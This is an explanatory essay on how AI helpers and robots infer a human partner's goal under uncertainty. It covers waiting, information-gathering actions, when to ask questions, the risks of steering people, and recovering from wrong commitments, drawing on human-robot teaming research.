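Random jolts don't solve the problem, because although they make it impossible to balance the ass on purpose, they can also push it into indecision by accident. A rule such as "if undecided, stop" doesn't solve it either, because the ass must then decide whether it is undecided. In a note on the history of *Buridan's Principle*, Lamport finds the same flaw in a newspaper article's proposal to settle very close elections by tossing a coin, since officials would still have to agree on whether the result was close enough.

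A software helper can still meet a deadline. Its probabilities are stored numbers, and a computer can pick the larger one, or the first if they are equal, in a fixed time. Lamport exempts such digital steps because each stored bit is clearly a 0 or a 1 when the computer reads it. His principle also concerns only whether a decision happens in time, so a helper that always chooses a crate by the fifth move can still choose the wrong one half the time.

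The principle does apply where continuous signals enter the computer. If the signal for the human's step arrives just as the helper reads its sensor, the circuit that registers whether it came in time can briefly fail to settle on an output. In a well-designed circuit, the chance that it is still unsettled falls exponentially with time, so engineers can make such failures negligible by giving it slightly longer to settle.

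A robot that converts its belief directly into motion can stall between two equally likely goals, like Buridan's ass. Suppose its speed towards goal L, in cells per step, equals the probability of L minus the probability of R. If that difference stayed at 0.02, the robot would take 50 steps to move one cell. At an exact tie it would never move, so it needs a separate rule for choosing a side.

Lamport suggests a safer arrangement for cases where a late decision would be dangerous. A driver heading for a tree in the middle of the road can slow down as the tree gets closer and stop before hitting it, even if choosing a side takes a long time. A helper carrying a heavy crate could likewise stop at a safe distance while the goals are tied.

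### Silence as evidence

Waiting can carry information if the time people take depends on what they know. *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI* (Yang, Gudavalli and Hu, 2026) studied this with a simplified version of the card game The Mind. Two players hold cards numbered from 1 to 100 and must together play them all in ascending order, without taking turns or communicating. Each sees only their own cards and those already played. A player with a low card should play soon, so a long wait suggests that the other player's cards are high.

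One of the computer partners in the study used Bayes' rule to interpret the silence. It played its lowest card once it calculated a probability of at least 0.85 that the other player had no lower card. Suppose the other player's lowest card is either 10 or 40 above the last card played. In the partner's model, the other player would still be waiting after five seconds about 37 per cent of the time with the nearer card and about 94 per cent of the time with the further one. Five seconds of silence therefore multiplies the odds of the further card by about 2.5.

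The researchers paired 150 people and several AI models with five such computer partners. Bayesian reasoning best explained how people played with the more sophisticated partners, but a constant waiting time often fitted better for play with simpler ones. People also made fewer mistakes as the game went on. With a Bayesian partner that adjusted its tempo, their error rate fell from 14.6 per cent in the first third of their cards to 10.7 per cent in the last.

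Yang and colleagues conclude that the AI models adapted much less than people did. GPT-6 Astra clearly fits this conclusion when playing with a partner that waited in proportion to the size of its card. The model's error rate stayed at about 9.5 per cent, while people's fell from 18.8 to 12.6. With the Bayesian partner, however, the model's error rate fell from 10.0 to 7.2 per cent, about the same proportion as the human improvement. The model's result came from only ten games, compared with 30 for people.

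AI agents that played through the same screen as people succeeded as often but took much longer. Models that received the game as text changed their timing when the researchers asked them for decisions more or less often. They seemed to respond partly to how many times they had already waited, rather than only to how many seconds had passed. Making a helper built on such a model check the scene four times a second instead of once could therefore change how long it waits at a tie.

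Waiting is unusually informative in the game because the right waiting time depends directly on the hidden card. A pause at (0,3) is equally likely for someone going to either crate, so it can't break the tie. The helper's own waiting may be more useful, because a human who knows that the helper acts as soon as it is confident can infer that it is unsure, and might then step sideways earlier. People in the study couldn't respond in this way because they could signal only by playing a card.

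### A teammate that hesitates on purpose

Some designers also add a delay to stop a fast AI from crowding out its human partner. Mayer and colleagues tested five AI teammates with 287 people, including one that used such a delay. In their game, the person and the AI each steer towards moving targets, and a target disappears once either catches it. The "Ignorant" AI ignored the person's choices. The "Omit" AI avoided any target the person had clicked on or would catch on the way. The "Delay" AI did the same, but it also paused before choosing each new target. It matched the length of the pause to the person's last five response times.

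With at most five targets on the screen, people scored more points with the Delay AI than with any other AI. The pause probably gave them time to claim a target first. But the team as a whole scored the most with the Ignorant AI, closely followed by the Omit AI.

People liked an AI that kept out of their way, but they didn't like it to pause. With few targets, 79 per cent preferred Delay to Ignorant, but 77 per cent preferred Omit to Delay. With up to 15 targets, 65 per cent still preferred Omit. Omit and Delay differ only in the pause, so comparing them tests its effect fairly directly, although only about 29 participants compared each pair of AIs. The Delay AI also paused even when it had nothing to learn by waiting, whereas a helper facing a tie waits for a move that might reveal which goal to choose.

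## Getting the human's next move, or an answer, to settle the question

When two or more goals seem equally likely, a helper can ask the human which one they are pursuing instead of waiting for a revealing move. It can also set up a situation in which the next move will show which goal the human has, because its own actions affect which moves make sense for the human.

### How much a move can reveal

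The formula for a belief's entropy, or uncertainty, is:

entropy = −(sum over every goal of p × log₂ p)

Entropy, measured in bits, is 0 when one goal is certain, 1 when two goals are equally likely, and 0.47 when one goal has a probability of 0.90 and the other 0.10. The *expected information gain* from watching the next move is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the move, with each possible move weighted by its probability.

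Suppose crates L and R are tied and the dock's tiny probability is ignored, so the entropy is 1 bit. At (0,3), a step north brings the human closer to both crates and leaves the tie in place. The human has a 0.50 chance of stepping sideways instead, which would lower the entropy to 0.47 bits. The expected entropy after the move is therefore 0.73 bits, a gain of 0.27 bits. At (0,6), the crates lie due west and due east, so the human has to turn to reach either one. The chance of a sideways step rises to 0.83 and the expected gain to 0.44 bits. But the human reaches (0,6) only after six moves, when even correct help would save nothing.

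The helper can make the human turn earlier. If it steps into (0,4) as the human reaches (0,3), the human can't go north. West is still on a shortest route to L and east is still on a shortest route to R, so turning early adds no steps.

| Human's position | Chance of a sideways step | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|
| In a corridor that leads only north | 0 | 0 bits |
| (0,3), open floor | 0.50 | 0.27 bits |
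| (0,6), open floor | 0.83 | 0.44 bits |
| (0,3), helper standing at (0,4) | 0.91 | 0.48 bits |

For a helper that first sees the human at (0,3), waiting for the human to make one move was worth about 1.3 steps. If the helper stands at (0,4), this rises to about 3.2 steps, provided the helper is already close by and the human walks around it instead of waiting for it to move.

A move can provide information about the human's goal without saving any steps, though. One that shows whether someone wants strawberries or blueberries in a smoothie may provide a whole bit, but it is useless to a robot whose next three jobs are the same for both.

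Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, used information gain to plan a self-driving car's movements. To find out whether a human driver was attentive, the car edged into the driver's lane. An attentive driver would react, while a distracted one might carry on at the same speed. The car chose its movements by adding the expected drop in entropy to its ordinary driving score, which included avoiding collisions. In simulation, it judged drivers' attentiveness more accurately than a car that only watched, which sometimes mistook distracted drivers for attentive ones. The active car also did better in a test with real drivers.

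Sadigh and colleagues expected the method to work for goals too. A robot might start helping with one goal to see whether the person objects. On the grid, the helper could set off towards L and watch the human's reaction, but it would have to walk back if L was the wrong goal.

### Critical decision points

In their 2026 work on robots that influence people, Ghose and colleagues look for situations where people with different goals would act differently. They call these *critical decision points*. For each goal, the robot has a *policy bank*, a collection of ways a person might pursue it. Averaging over the bank gives the probability of each next action under that goal. The robot then measures how much the goals disagree:

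disagreement at a state = sum over every pair of goals of the distance between their action probabilities

A state is a critical decision point if this sum exceeds a limit the designer sets. One possible distance is the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It is 0 when every action is equally likely under both goals and 1 when the goals have no action in common. For the two crates, it is 0.40 at (0,3) and 0.67 at (0,6).

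With the pairs that include the dock added, the sum is 1.87 at (0,3) and 2.00 at (0,6), so the two places now look almost equally revealing. Much of the disagreement is between the dock and the crates, which the human's steps north have already settled. Information gain avoids this problem because it depends on the current belief. Ghose and colleagues see that dependence as a weakness, since a robot can keep exploring whatever it is unsure about, even where the person's actions are unlikely to reveal the goal.

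In the cooking task, the robot compares the belief based on the person's past actions with the belief that a possible future sequence of actions would produce. A sequence that would change the belief more counts as more informative.

### Looking ahead

The robot chooses each action by *receding-horizon planning*, which means planning several actions ahead, carrying out only the first and then planning again. It builds a tree of possible futures, up to four actions deep, in which the robot and the person take turns. A full tree would be too large, so the robot usually considers only the five most likely actions at each point, which still allows up to 625 futures.

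It gives each future a cost:

cost = λ₁ × task cost + λ₂ × informativeness cost

The task cost is meant to favour *general* actions, which are useful for many recipes, and the informativeness cost is meant to favour futures that would change the belief. The robot picks the future with the lowest total cost, so a designer copying the method must make sure that useful and informative futures score low. The printed formulas are unclear about this because, in them, generality and disagreement are also scores that rise when an action is more useful or a state more revealing.

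Ghose and colleagues set λ₁ to 1 and λ₂ to 10. The two costs are on different scales, so these weights don't make information ten times as important. The robot estimates its beliefs with a neural network trained on 300,000 action sequences, 10,000 for each of 30 recipes. On sequences held back from training, the network identified the right recipe 84 per cent of the time.

### Why doing the shared chores reveals the goal

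General actions help whichever recipe the person has chosen, and they also make the person's next action more revealing. Suppose the robot thinks the person is making either oatmeal or a parfait, both of which need a spoon. The robot learns nothing about the recipe if the person fetches the spoon. If the robot fetches it instead, the person has to do something else, such as fetching salt for oatmeal or sugar for a parfait.

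The same thing happens with salad and stew. The robot finishes gathering the ingredients the two dishes share, and the person then puts the kale in either the bowl or the pan. In related work on people who change their goals, Ghose and colleagues explain that this works because neither partner can repeat an action, so once the robot has done the shared actions, only the more specific ones are left. The effect would be weaker in a real kitchen, where the person could also wait, tidy up or fetch a second spoon.

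A test of the two parts of the cost supports this explanation. A robot that considered only generality predicted the recipe well but wasted steps by avoiding specific jobs that needed doing. A robot that considered only informativeness wasted fewer steps but predicted the recipe poorly. Doing the shared chores therefore seems to reveal the goal even when the robot isn't trying to learn it. The combined cost did better than either part alone on every measure.

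### Results on 30 recipes

The main test used simulated people making 30 recipes, which took an average of 18.7 steps each with no wasted steps. Ghose and colleagues also ran two demonstrations with a real robot arm, in which one of the researchers made a smoothie and then a parfait. The table gives the extra steps with each method.

| Method | Simulation (average) | Smoothie | Parfait |
|---|---|---|---|
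| Critical decision points with action history | 0.70 | 1 | 3 |
| Information gain | 7.02 | 7 | 8 |
| Critical decision points without action history | 9.46 | 7 | 8 |
| Bayesian Delegation | 11.0 | 10 | 10 |

The best method made its last wrong guess about halfway through the recipe, but it wasted less than one step. Its general actions were often useful even when its guess was wrong.

The information-gain robot, adapted from the self-driving car, tended to become confident too early. It fetched an onion when the recipe was a smoothie and a tomato when it was a parfait. Ghose and colleagues blame its preference for immediate information over broadly useful work. Another possible cause is that the robot counted its own planned actions as evidence. When the robot fetches an onion, the sequence of actions looks more like making a stew, but the robot has learned nothing about what the person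 wants. A helper should use its own actions to predict how the person will respond, and update its belief only from the response.

The robot without action history judged each situation separately, so it chose combinations that appear in no recipe, such as a glass and a mixing spoon. The person then had to do most of the useful work, even though each of the robot's choices could look informative by itself.

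The Bayesian Delegation helper acted on its leading guess while many recipes were still plausible, and its early mistakes built up. When helping to make the smoothie, it poured tomato into the pan instead of the blender and added lettuce.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) developed that method in *Too many cooks* for a different problem, in which all the agents know the recipe but not who is doing which part. Each agent infers the most likely division of labour and acts on it, at the same time as the others. In their tests, pairs of these agents finished in an average of 35.3 steps, compared with 37.6 for agents that started with the same beliefs but never updated them. With three agents, the averages were 34.5 and 41.3. The method's inferences also matched those of 45 human observers better than four alternatives did.

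Ghose and colleagues had to adapt the method to an unknown recipe and strict turn-taking, so its 11.0 extra steps are evidence against committing to the leading recipe too soon, but not against the method in its original setting.

The simulated people never made mistakes or changed their minds, and their recipes came from the same collection the robot had trained on. In the two demonstrations, the researcher always took the same first action, which made the comparison fairer but didn't show how the robot would perform with someone unfamiliar with it.

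### When a question is worth the interruption

A question can settle the goal at once, but the person has to stop and answer. The helper should ask if

expected payoff with the answer − expected payoff of the best choice without it > cost of asking

At (0,3), a truthful answer lets the helper save 6 steps. Without an answer, the helper's best choice is to keep watching, which is worth about 2.7 steps. The helper should therefore ask if the combined delay to it and the human is less than 3.3 steps. If the helper waits one step for the answer and the human loses one step giving it, the combined delay is 2 steps, so the helper should ask.

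Once the human has stepped west, L has a probability of 0.90 and the helper can commit to it. Asking first would avoid a mistake in one case in ten. A mistake costs 14 steps, because the helper loses the 6 it would have saved and adds 8. When the alternative is to commit now, the value of the answer is therefore

(1 − probability of the leading goal) × 14

At a probability of 0.90, the expected loss from committing to a wrong goal is 1.4 steps, so a question that takes 2 steps is no longer worthwhile. The helper should commit without asking once the probability passes 0.86.

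The answer must also be reliable. If people gave the wrong answer one time in ten, or the helper misheard them that often, acting on the answer at (0,3) would save only 4.6 steps on average. The question would then be worth 1.9 steps instead of 3.3, so the helper should keep watching.

Macke, Mirsky and Stone (2021), in *Expected Value of Communication for Planning in Ad Hoc Teamwork*, apply the same rule to a robot that fetches tools for a worker. They point out that a question can be useful only while the worker's movements still fit more than one goal and those goals require different actions from the robot. If the robot has to walk to the same toolbox for either goal, it can set off without asking and may learn the goal on the way.

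Their robot also estimates how soon the worker's movements will reveal the goal. If two routes can overlap for ten steps but usually separate after two, asking is worth much less than the worst case suggests. In simulations with 50 workstations, the robot could ask whether the goal was in any group of stations it chose. This method did much better than simpler rules for choosing questions when there was a penalty for each station named, and about as well when there wasn't. The simulated workers always took a shortest route and answered truthfully.

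### What interruptions cost people

A question burdens a person beyond the time it takes to answer. Mannem, Macke and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming*, measured some of this extra burden. Thirty people aged 18 to 22 memorised ten words, walked to a workstation and wrote down what they remembered. On the way, a robot secretly controlled by an operator asked where they were going so that it could bring the right pen.

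The robot's questions hardly affected memory. People recalled about 75 per cent of the words whether or not it asked them anything, and only one of 27 comparisons showed a significant difference. But people rated the robot as less helpful when it asked. They found it more distracting if it asked an open question ("What station are you going to?") or spoke from five metres away. Yes-or-no questions didn't significantly affect distraction, and it made no clear difference whether the robot asked at the start or halfway through.

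The study probably exaggerates how much people would dislike useful questions. The robot brought the right pen whatever they answered, so asking never improved its help. The trial without a question also always came first, when people were fresh. Even so, most differences in ratings were under one point on a five-point scale. For the two crates, the results suggest asking "Are you going to the left crate?" from nearby. With only two likely goals, a yes or no identifies the right one as well as the answer to an open question would.

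### Combining actions with language

People can also volunteer information that narrows down the goal without naming it. Someone who asks for "something sweet and healthy" and fetches oats could be making fruit oatmeal or a fruit parfait. Bidirectional Action–Language Inference (BALI), the method that Ghose and colleagues compared with GOOD, uses both what people say and what they do.

A language model keeps a one-sentence summary of the person's preferences and actions, proposes possible recipes and scores how well each fits. The robot then looks ahead through sequences of actions and favours those that suit the likely recipes and the stated preferences. Before planning, it decides whether to ask a question. The rule is to ask when

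entropy > interruption cost × log(number of possible goals)

The logarithm of the number of goals is the highest possible entropy, so dividing by it gives an uncertainty score between 0 and 1. With two crates, the score is 1 when they are equally likely and 0.47 when one has a probability of 0.90. The interruption cost is highest just after a question and then falls steadily to a minimum, which discourages the robot from asking several questions in a row.

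The robot considers the possible answers to each question, then asks the question it expects to lower the entropy most. "Do you want something warm or chilled?" works well when the options are oatmeal and parfait, because each answer leaves only one of them.

This rule leaves out what the robot would do with the answer. If two tied recipes both needed oats next, BALI could still interrupt, whereas Macke and colleagues' robot would fetch the oats. BALI's rule is easier to apply, though, because it doesn't require estimating the payoff of every possible action.

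Ghose and colleagues ran 967 simulated cooking sessions, averaging 22.7 steps each. Without a list of recipes, a small language model that used only the stated preferences caused 13.1 unnecessary steps per session, and a planner that used only actions caused 11.8. BALI averaged 4.9 when the robot could not ask questions, 4.1 when it could, and 3.1 when it also used a larger language model. It asked an average of 1.9 questions per session.

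With the small model, about two questions saved less than one step. If answering each question takes the person as much effort as even half a step, the questions add more work than they save. They saved even less when the robot had the full list of recipes and many examples of how to make each one, with an average of 1.2 questions eliminating the remaining 0.12 of an unnecessary step. The questions did raise the share of correct guesses from 68 to 95 per cent, but the robot had already been doing useful work while it was unsure.

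Two results for BALI with questions but without the list are hard to reconcile. Its last wrong guess reportedly came within the first 7 per cent of the session, but its first guess was right at only 75 to 79 per cent of time steps. If it made no wrong guesses after that point, its first guess should have been right at no fewer than 93 per cent of time steps. The two measures may have used different definitions of a correct guess.

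The simulated people always gave useful answers. Three other trials paired a real robot with members of the research group who hadn't worked on BALI. In one, someone asked for "something healthy" and fetched vegetables, and the robot asked whether they would use the pan or the bowl. They chose the bowl, so the robot helped make a salad, although they marked one of its actions as a mistake. The robot needed 12 to 14 seconds of computation at each step, which may annoy people more than the question does.

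### Influencing the person being observed

A helper that steers people towards actions that reveal their goals, usually without telling them, can distort both their choices and the evidence. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) makes a similar point about vehicles that talk to drivers and adapt to their responses. Such a vehicle helps shape the behaviour it observes, so earlier findings about drivers may not apply.

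On the grid, the helper at (0,4) assumes that people walk round it on the side nearer their crate. If half of them instead always pass obstacles on the left, a step west justifies a probability of only about 0.63 for L, not 0.90, because some people would step west just to get round the helper, whichever crate they want. The helper should therefore learn how people move when it is in their way, rather than rely on how they walk across an open floor.

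The best defence of steering is that the actions are useful anyway. Oatmeal and a parfait both need a spoon, so a considerate helper might fetch one even if it already knew the recipe. This defence is convincing for most shared chores, but it doesn't cover a helper that blocks (0,4), which does no useful work, or a car that edges into someone's lane to test their reactions. Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to find out how people feel about being probed this way.

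The technique also works against the person's interests. Ghose and colleagues used it in a game of hide-and-seek, where a robot tried to catch another robot controlled by a person. The seeker let itself be seen so that the hider would flee towards a critical decision point, then kept out of sight and watched which way the hider went. In 30 trials with real robots and a researcher controlling the hider, the seeker took an average of 27 time steps to catch the hider. A seeker that only tried to get close took 24 steps longer.

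A designer can check whether steering makes the helper less useful to the person by planning each action twice, once with the reward for information and once without. If the helper would fetch the spoon in both cases, the person loses nothing. If it would otherwise have done something more useful, the difference in expected benefit is what the person loses so that the helper can infer their goal more easily.

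This check assumes that the person already has a goal. Someone who hasn't decided between oatmeal and a parfait may choose the parfait because the robot has just fetched a glass. The robot would then treat the choice as evidence that the person already wanted the parfait. A question such as "warm or chilled?" can also influence an undecided person, but they know they are being asked and can say they haven't decided.

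## How a wrong commitment persists and how a helper can recover

Suppose the human in the running example wants crate R. After three steps north, the human steps west to (−1,3) to let a colleague pass. The helper gives L a probability of 0.90 and commits to it. Even a well-calibrated helper will make this mistake, because one in ten people who step west there want R.

To prepare L, the helper rolls a long rack away from it and leaves the rack across the six cells from (−1,4) to (4,4). The rack does not lengthen the route to L, but it stands between the human and R. The human's distance to R rises from 7 steps to 9, and the shortest route there now begins with another step west.

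The table shows the belief in L as the human walks round the rack. With the old map, the helper calculates likelihoods as if it had never moved the rack.

| Human's move | Belief in L, old map | Belief in L, current map |
|---|---|---|
| West to (−1,3), before the helper moves the rack | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| West to (−2,3) | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| North to (−2,4) | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| North to (−2,5) | 0.99 | 0.76 |
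| East to (−1,5) | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| East to (0,5) | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| East to (1,5) | 0.10 | below 0.01 |

On the old map, the second step west looks nine times as likely under L as under R, so the detour that the helper caused raises the probability of L to 0.99. On the current map, the step is equally likely under both crates, so the probabilities don't change. The steps north then favour R slightly, because someone going to L could just as well have kept going west. The helper prefers R after one step east with the current map, but needs three steps with the old one.

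The human may also give up and accept L, which is now 4 steps closer than R. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017) accounts for this with a probability that a person switches to a goal the robot indicates. If half the people who want R would accept L, the probability that someone who ends up at L wanted it from the start is 0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.05), or about 0.95. A helper that ignores switching will calculate a probability above 0.99.

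The helper can stay committed to L because of three faults, each of which needs a different remedy. It may have stopped updating, it may misread the human's moves that its own help caused, or it may count its own actions as evidence of what the human wants.

### When the belief or the plan stops changing

A helper that never reconsiders, like the threshold helper Shen and colleagues tested, keeps working on L even when the human is standing at R. After committing to a goal, a helper should act on it but keep updating its belief about what the human's goal is.

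A helper must also update its plan when its belief changes. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) describes language-model agents that correctly infer that a partner has switched jobs but keep following the plan they chose for the partner's old job. The paper calls this the *belief-action gap*.

Even a helper that updates both can respond too slowly. Aronson and Short (2024), in *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems*, study robots that combine a person's steering with their own assistance. They point out that the running total of log-odds has no limit, so a person who changes goals must put in effort proportional to the effort they put into the old goal before the robot registers the change. If the crates were far apart, a human who had taken five steps west would need five steps east just to make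 the two crates equally likely again.

Their remedy is to shrink the old total before adding the new evidence:

new log-odds = k × old log-odds + evidence from the latest move

Here k is a number between 0 and 1. With k at 0.5, the odds for L can't exceed 81 to 1, however many steps west the human takes. One step east then restores the tie, and another gives R a probability of 0.90. Like the goal-change step, this method makes old evidence fade even when the human hasn't changed goals. For example, a step north, which favours neither crate, would lower the probability of L from 0.90 to 0.75. Aronson and Short leave testing with users to future work.

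### When help changes what the human does

Keeping the map current solves the problem with the rack, but people also act differently because they know they are getting help. Many goal-recognition methods assume that this knowledge doesn't affect how people act.

In *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance*, Aronson and Short (2024) tested that assumption with 24 people who used arrow keys to steer a fast-moving ball into bubbles on a screen. In one version, they had direct control. In another, a program averaged their input with its own. In a third, the program alone controlled the ball and used the key presses only to infer which bubble the person wanted.

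People popped more bubbles with more assistance, but they also changed how they used the keys. When the program had full control, ten people described pressing keys at random and eight described giving very little input. With direct control, only one described pressing at random and nobody described giving very little input. The program still treated every key press as evidence of a goal.

In a second experiment, 30 people steered a robot arm to pick up one of two cups of sweets while the "assistance" pulled it towards three false goals. When the person and the assistance shared control equally, people succeeded in 42 of 120 attempts (35 per cent). The 16 people who had succeeded at most once then tried an easier version, in which their input counted for 80 per cent and the arm moved at half speed. They succeeded in 61 of 64 attempts (95 per cent).

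The larger share, the lower speed and practice could all have contributed to that improvement. Every round included the false assistance, so the experiment doesn't measure how much harm it did. But people clearly learned to work against it. Some found positions where the arm would stay steady over a cup. One began by moving the joystick around to see how the arm responded, which a goal-recognition program could easily mistake for movement towards a goal.

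People also respond to what they think an AI intends. *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (Yu, Kasumba and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a person and an AI who need both a fire extinguisher and a hydrant but can't talk. If the AI heads for the hydrant, the person can infer its goal and fetch the extinguisher. Similarly, a human who sees the helper going to L might take the same step east towards R whether the helper has the wrong crate or the job needs both crates and L is taken care of.

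Yu and colleagues tested this idea in a grid game where two players score by reaching matching goals without communicating. They trained one AI to expect people to ignore its intentions and another, Belief-AI, to expect people to infer its goal from its moves. Belief-AI scored higher than the other AI with simulated people who made such inferences (0.77 against 0.66), but lower with those who didn't (0.58 against 0.63).

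They then divided 400 real people among five AI designs, and Belief-AI did significantly better than the others. This suggests that people in the game adjusted to what they thought the AI intended. However, participants were free to choose either goal, so there was no private goal for the AI to get wrong. The experiment supports modelling people's reactions, but it doesn't test recovery from a wrong commitment.

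### When the helper treats its own actions as evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains this error with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows the prize's location always opens the right box, so an observer can infer the location from the expert's choice. A program that imitates the expert without knowing the location has to pick a box at random. If it then treats its own choice as the expert's, it becomes certain of finding the prize, whichever box it picked, even though the correct probability is still one half.

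A helper can make the same mistake at (0,3), where the two crates are equally likely to be the goal. Suppose it assumes that a human who wants L would plan for the helper to work on L with probability 0.9, and that a human who wants R would do so with probability 0.1. The helper tosses a coin and starts work on L. If it counts its own action as evidence, its probability for L rises from 0.50 to 0.90, and a second action raises it to 0.99, even though the human hasn't moved.

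*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* sets out why the helper must leave its own actions out of the calculation. The article models a human who makes a joint plan for both partners and then carries out the human's part. For someone watching from outside, the right update is

new belief ∝ old belief × likelihood of both partners' actions

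because the outside observer treats both partners' actions as products of the same plan. The helper doesn't know that plan and chooses its actions using its own belief. Its update should therefore be

new belief ∝ old belief × likelihood of the human's action

In the article's example, a helper has not moved so far. If it treats its own inaction as part of the human's plan, it may infer that the human has a goal that needs no help, which gives it a reason to keep doing nothing.

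In causal inference, the helper's actions are called *interventions*. An intervention gives no evidence about the causes that would normally produce the action, but it still has effects. The helper should therefore not treat its own moving of the rack as evidence of what the human wanted beforehand, but it should account for the rack's new position when interpreting the human's next step. Ignoring the rack altogether would repeat the old-map error.

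The argument is sound, but the article's experiments don't test it, because the researchers fixed the helper's belief before it began to act. If the human asks for L, the request is valid evidence, but the helper should count it only once, not again when it carries out the request.

### Testing each move for surprise

Goel and colleagues built an agent called BayesBeliefAgent. Before updating its belief, the agent checks whether its partner's latest actions make sense under its current best guess. If it checked after the update, the best guess might already have changed to one that explains the actions, which would hide the contradiction.

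The agent interrupts its own work only if all these conditions hold:

- The partner's recent actions have a likelihood below 0.04 under the current guess.
- The guess has a probability of at least 0.65 and has stayed the same for three updates.
- The agent is in the middle of a task and is not in the six-step pause that follows each interruption.

It then gives a language model the updated belief and asks for a new plan.

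A designer can't simply copy the 0.04 threshold to the grid, because the printed formula multiplies the likelihoods of up to ten recent actions. Where two moves towards L are equally good, each has a likelihood of only 0.45. Five such moves in a row have a joint likelihood of 0.018, which is below the threshold, so the test would report a contradiction while the human walked efficiently to L. The designer can avoid this by testing moves individually or by comparing their likelihood with that of the best moves available.

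Goel and colleagues tested the agent in Burrito, a version of the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, with 12 simulated partners who preferred different kitchen jobs. They measured the belief-action gap as the share of decisions in which the agent correctly identified the partner's job but chose or continued work that didn't complement it. The table compares their agent with ProAgent, an existing language-model planner.

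| Kitchen layout | Partner's job identified correctly (BayesBeliefAgent, ProAgent) | Belief-action gap (BayesBeliefAgent, ProAgent) |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 0.79, 0.78 | 0.20, 0.41 |
| Ring | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.28, 0.38 |
| Forced Coordination | 0.61, 0.60 | 0.42, 0.47 |

The two agents recognised the partner's job about equally well, so the improvement came from acting on what they recognised. One appendix caption describes the comparison agent as BayesBeliefAgent with interruptions switched off, so it isn't entirely clear which agent produced the second set of figures.

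The surprise test also greatly reduced replanning. With one group of partners in the open kitchen, BayesBeliefAgent replanned 2.0 times per episode and scored 1,533. Replanning every ten steps scored 1,490 with 43 replans. Replanning whenever the partner finished a job or picked up a relevant item scored 1,510 with 169 replans, and letting a language model decide when to replan scored 1,480 with 119. With another group, however, BayesBeliefAgent scored only 337, while replanning every ten steps scored 515.

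In five of seven settings, the full agent had a reliably smaller belief-action gap than the version that couldn't interrupt itself, but it scored reliably higher in only two. Systems trained by reinforcement learning scored higher than BayesBeliefAgent in most settings. The tests had no human partners, and the agent tracked short jobs such as chopping and washing, which change often. Someone fetching a crate may keep one goal throughout, so a surprising move is more likely to be a slip.

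### Dropping a correct goal too soon

A helper that reacts to every surprise can abandon a correct goal. In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) compared "bold" agents, which finish a plan before reconsidering it, with "cautious" ones, which reconsider at every opportunity. How well each did depended on how quickly the environment changed.

On the open grid, when two moves are equally good, a human going to L steps away from it about one time in ten. Over five such moves, the chance of at least one such odd step is 41 per cent, so a helper that dropped L at the first one would often be wrong. Requiring two odd steps in a row reduces the chance to about 4 per cent but delays recovery. If the human wants R, half the moves between the crates' columns would be odd for someone going to L. On a wide enough floor, the first odd move then comes after two moves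 on average, and the first two in a row after six.

After a surprising move, the helper does better to recalculate the probabilities than to switch goals automatically. If L has a probability of 0.99, one step east lowers it to 0.90, and the helper may well be right to continue. If L starts at 0.90, the same step produces a tie, and the helper should pause before doing anything hard to undo.

BayesBeliefAgent did somewhat worse when Goel and colleagues made its test either stricter or more lenient. With the default likelihood limit of 0.04, its belief-action gap was 0.17. With a limit of 0.02, the gap was 0.23 and the agent replanned 0.8 times per episode. With 0.06, the gap was 0.19 and it replanned 5.6 times. The differences in the gap are small, and Goel and colleagues varied the limit with only one group of partners in one kitchen.

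*Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a similar trade-off in software that detects changes during training. Settings that detected a change sooner also raised many more alarms before the change happened.

To recover, a helper has to detect that its partner's behaviour has changed and then adapt to the change. In *Belief Dynamics for Detecting Behavioral Shifts in Safe Collaborative Manipulation* (2026), detecting such changes reduced later collisions from 2.34 per episode to between 0.99 and 1.29. With a different episode length, every method tested detected more than 95 per cent of changes, and the methods differed mainly in how well they adapted afterwards.

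### Help that is easy to undo

A helper can limit the harm from a wrong guess by doing the reversible part of a job first. Suppose preparing L involves fetching a strap and moving the rack, and the order doesn't affect the total time. If the helper fetches the strap first, it sees another of the person's moves before it moves the rack and blocks the way to R.

Of 1,000 people who have just stepped west to (−1,3), about 900 want L and 100 want R. About 45 from each group will step east next. If the helper pauses when someone steps east, it avoids moving the rack for 45 of the 100 people who want R and delays help for only 45 of the 900 who want L.

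When a person and a robot control the same arm, the robot's share of control determines whether the person can correct it. If each has half and they push equally hard in opposite directions, the arm doesn't move. *Learning to Share Autonomy Across Repeated Interaction* (2021) describes a similar deadlock, in which the user wanted to open a drawer but the robot's only possible goals were a notepad and some tape. The robot mistook the user's first movements for a reach for the notepad, then resisted when the user steered towards the drawer. Giving the person more than half the control lets them overcome an equally strong command from the robot, but it also weakens the robot's help when it has the right goal. In the bubble game, where the assistance was useful, people scored highest when the program had full control.

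Giving the robot full control also limits where a person can steer it. Aronson and Short show mathematically that, in open space, the person can only shift an invisible target among the listed goals, and the robot moves towards that target. They compare this to controlling a car's speed only through cruise control. On the grid, the person could never get the robot to the toolbox at (−6,3), because the toolbox lies outside the triangle formed by L, R and the dock.

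A person can't correct a helper's wrong commitment if the controls no longer let them move towards another goal. *Shared Autonomy with Learned Latent Actions* (Jeon, Losey and Sadigh, 2020) describes a robot arm that interpreted the same joystick movement differently as its confidence grew. While the arm was unsure, left and right chose between two cups. Once it was confident, they adjusted the angle of the grasp. Simulated users who changed their minds late had no joystick movement that would take the arm to the other cup. The researchers fixed this by training the controller to keep some input available for moving towards each goal.

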